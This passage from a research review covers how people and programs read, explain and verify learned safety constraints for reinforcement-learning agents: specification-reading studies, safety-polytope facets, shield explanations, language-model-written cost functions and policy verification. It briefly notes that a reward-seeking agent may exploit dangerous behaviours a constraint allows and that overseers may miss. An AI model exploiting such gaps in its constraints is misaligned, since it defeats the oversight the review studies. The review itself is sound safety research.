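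Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's accuracy by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time only as valid or invalid. One group just gave answers. The other two had to draw three winning routes that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, a program checked the routes and rejected any that broke the specification.

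| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the group without feedback, about a third of the routes broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Even correct routes could mislead, because three safe routes do not show that a fourth is safe. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and look for a way it could get caught.

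Participants in these studies had to consider every behaviour that a specification allowed, and also whether the player would reach the goal, which a pure safety constraint need not guarantee. The studies therefore do not show that people would misread a plain speed limit. But people approving a constraint for an agent must likewise consider everything it allows, because an agent seeking reward may find a dangerous behaviour that they missed.

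Following a rule is easier than judging whether it is a good one. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a trained player of the video game MsPacman and asked them to work out which action it would choose in four situations. In one published example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7. A neural network computes these features, which have no names, so a person could follow the tree perfectly without knowing whether action 7 leads towards a ghost.

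A tree that imitates a network can also misrepresent it. In a lunar-landing task, one of the trees Qian and colleagues tested agreed with the original policy in only 78% of states. Baert and colleagues' trees don't have this problem, because the agent trains on the same formula that people read.

### Weights, faces and facets

A linear cost can be as easy to read as a short rule. If collisions have a weight of 50 and short gaps a weight of 1, a reader can see the trade-off and disagree with it. Anyone could also spot the error in the example with three drivers, where two of the learned limits required some tailgating and some speeding. The budget is harder to judge because it limits an expected discounted total, which nobody can observe on a single trip.

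Reading the constraint becomes impractical when the hull has many faces. With four features and 200 demonstrators, roughly the numbers in the intersection experiment, a hull can have up to 19,700 faces. Each face may combine all four features in a different proportion.

When a network learns the features, a single weight means little by itself. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to find out what each flat boundary, or facet, of their Safety Polytope detects. They used the BeaverTails texts but trained the polytope without the 14 harm category labels. They measured how far each text violated each facet, then calculated the mutual information between the violations and each label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For each category, they divided all the values by the highest one, so the most informative facet scored 1.

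The encoder is a small network that turns the model's activations into features. Without it, one facet could respond to many kinds of harm. Facet 36, for example, scored above 0.93 for eight of the 14 categories. With the encoder, high scores were more often isolated, so the facets were more specialised.

The best facet scores 1 even if it provides almost no information, so a score of 1 does not mean that a facet detects a category well. Chen and colleagues also hid the context around harmful terms in texts about child abuse and measured how much each facet's response changed. Facet 7 was most sensitive to kidnapping, Facet 22 to sexual content and Facet 26 to bullying.

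Specialised facets should make corrections easier. If the polytope blocked too many harmless texts about bullying, a designer could relax the threshold of Facet 26, whereas relaxing the old Facet 36 might weaken protection against eight kinds of harm. Chen and colleagues did not test such corrections. A label such as "bullying" describes what tends to trigger a facet, but not where the boundary between allowed and forbidden texts lies, so finding an error still requires testing examples.

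### Explaining a safety shield

A safety shield is a program that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use a safety requirement written by people and a model of the environment to compute the risk of every action in every state. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. Its decisions fill a table that may have hundreds of thousands of entries, so the researchers use three levels of trees to explain the shield.

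Suppose a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The distance is between 3 and 10 metres, so the top tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are safe and others are not. A second tree shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is below 5 metres. If the user asks why the car may not keep its speed, a third tree shows that the car would move to position 5 and from there would crash within two steps even if it braked.

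The top two trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. The table shows their sizes for a simulated motorway, with the second-level trees averaged:

| Motorway | Shield entries | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the top tree | Nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
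| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Splitting the explanation into levels helped most when the car could change its speed. People also helped by supplying measurements, such as the distance to the nearest car in each lane.

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the size of the trees and leave a user study to future work. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) likewise counts a tree's leaves and says that controlled user studies are still needed. Size may be a poor substitute for such studies. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the length and nesting of a specification did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex ones.

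The third tree gives users something the participants in those experiments lacked, a concrete example of how an action leads to harm. But the program builds this tree only for actions that the shield classifies as unsafe. The tree can therefore help a user see when the shield is too strict, but not when the shield wrongly allows a dangerous action.

To correct such a shield, a designer changes the requirement, the risk threshold or the model and recomputes the shield. For the motorways, the computation took at most 50 seconds. If the model is accurate, the new shield also keeps the risk of each allowed action below the threshold wherever a safe action exists.

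### Cost functions written by a language model

Another approach starts with a safety rule in ordinary language. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data*, give a language model this rule, a description of the task and the meaning of each measurement. The language model then writes a cost function that labels states as safe or unsafe.

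A program checks the function against data. The function must mark all of the known unsafe examples (up to 100) as unsafe, and the share of safe examples it marks as unsafe must fall within a chosen range. If the function fails either test, the language model receives feedback and tries again. The method, called PROCO, then uses a learned model of the robot's motion to simulate possible futures and find states that are still safe but will unavoidably lead to a violation.

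Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms that learn from recorded data, and tested them on 17 simulated tasks with only safe recordings. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe:

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, without and with PROCO | Average cost, without and with | Average reward, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2, 8 | 6.99, 1.44 | 0.38, 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1, 12 | 4.96, 0.69 | 0.38, 0.11 |
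| FISOR | 0, 15 | 10.70, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.14 |

Safety improved greatly, but the agents lost at least half of their reward. Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out the data checks, so the language model's first attempt was not reliable enough to use unchecked.

The experiments measured how the agents performed, not whether people could find mistakes in the generated functions. A difference between the code and the verbal rule is not necessarily a mistake, because the language model is instructed to be stricter than the rule and count states close to danger as unsafe too. A reader therefore has to judge whether the extra margin is sensible.

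If a fixed function correctly marks 100 randomly chosen unsafe states in the automatic check, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such states. We can be less confident if the language model can revise the function after feedback on the same examples, and the estimate does not apply to kinds of danger that the examples do not represent.

### Proofs that don't need a reader

A constraint that is too long to read can still be easy to prove things about. For a convex hull, linear programming can find the most tailgating that any accepted policy could do, even if the hull has thousands of faces. In the example with three drivers, that maximum is a total of 5. For the motorway formula, a program can check the clauses against a requirement such as "a car alone on the road may use the right-hand lane". It would find the debatable clause, but only if somebody thought to state that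 requirement. People who read the formula can notice a problem they had not thought to ask about.

A program can also find and correct errors automatically. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision-tree policies. The program starts with a region that contains all possible starting states and works out which states the policy could reach after each step. The tree's thresholds divide a region into pieces, each with a single action, which makes the calculation easier. If a piece could leave the safe set, the program traces it back to earlier states, trains the policy further from there, and repeats the check.

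In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, this process turned a failing policy into one that provably reached the goal within 200 steps in 53 of 60 runs. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still well short of the full 200. Good average performance did not reliably indicate safety in the pole task, where one policy with nearly the highest possible reward was provably safe for only 27 steps.

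König and colleagues specify the safe set themselves, and the proof cannot show that they chose the right one. If a designer used the learned motorway formula to define the safe set, a successful proof would guarantee that the car never drives straight ahead in the right-hand lane of an empty road.
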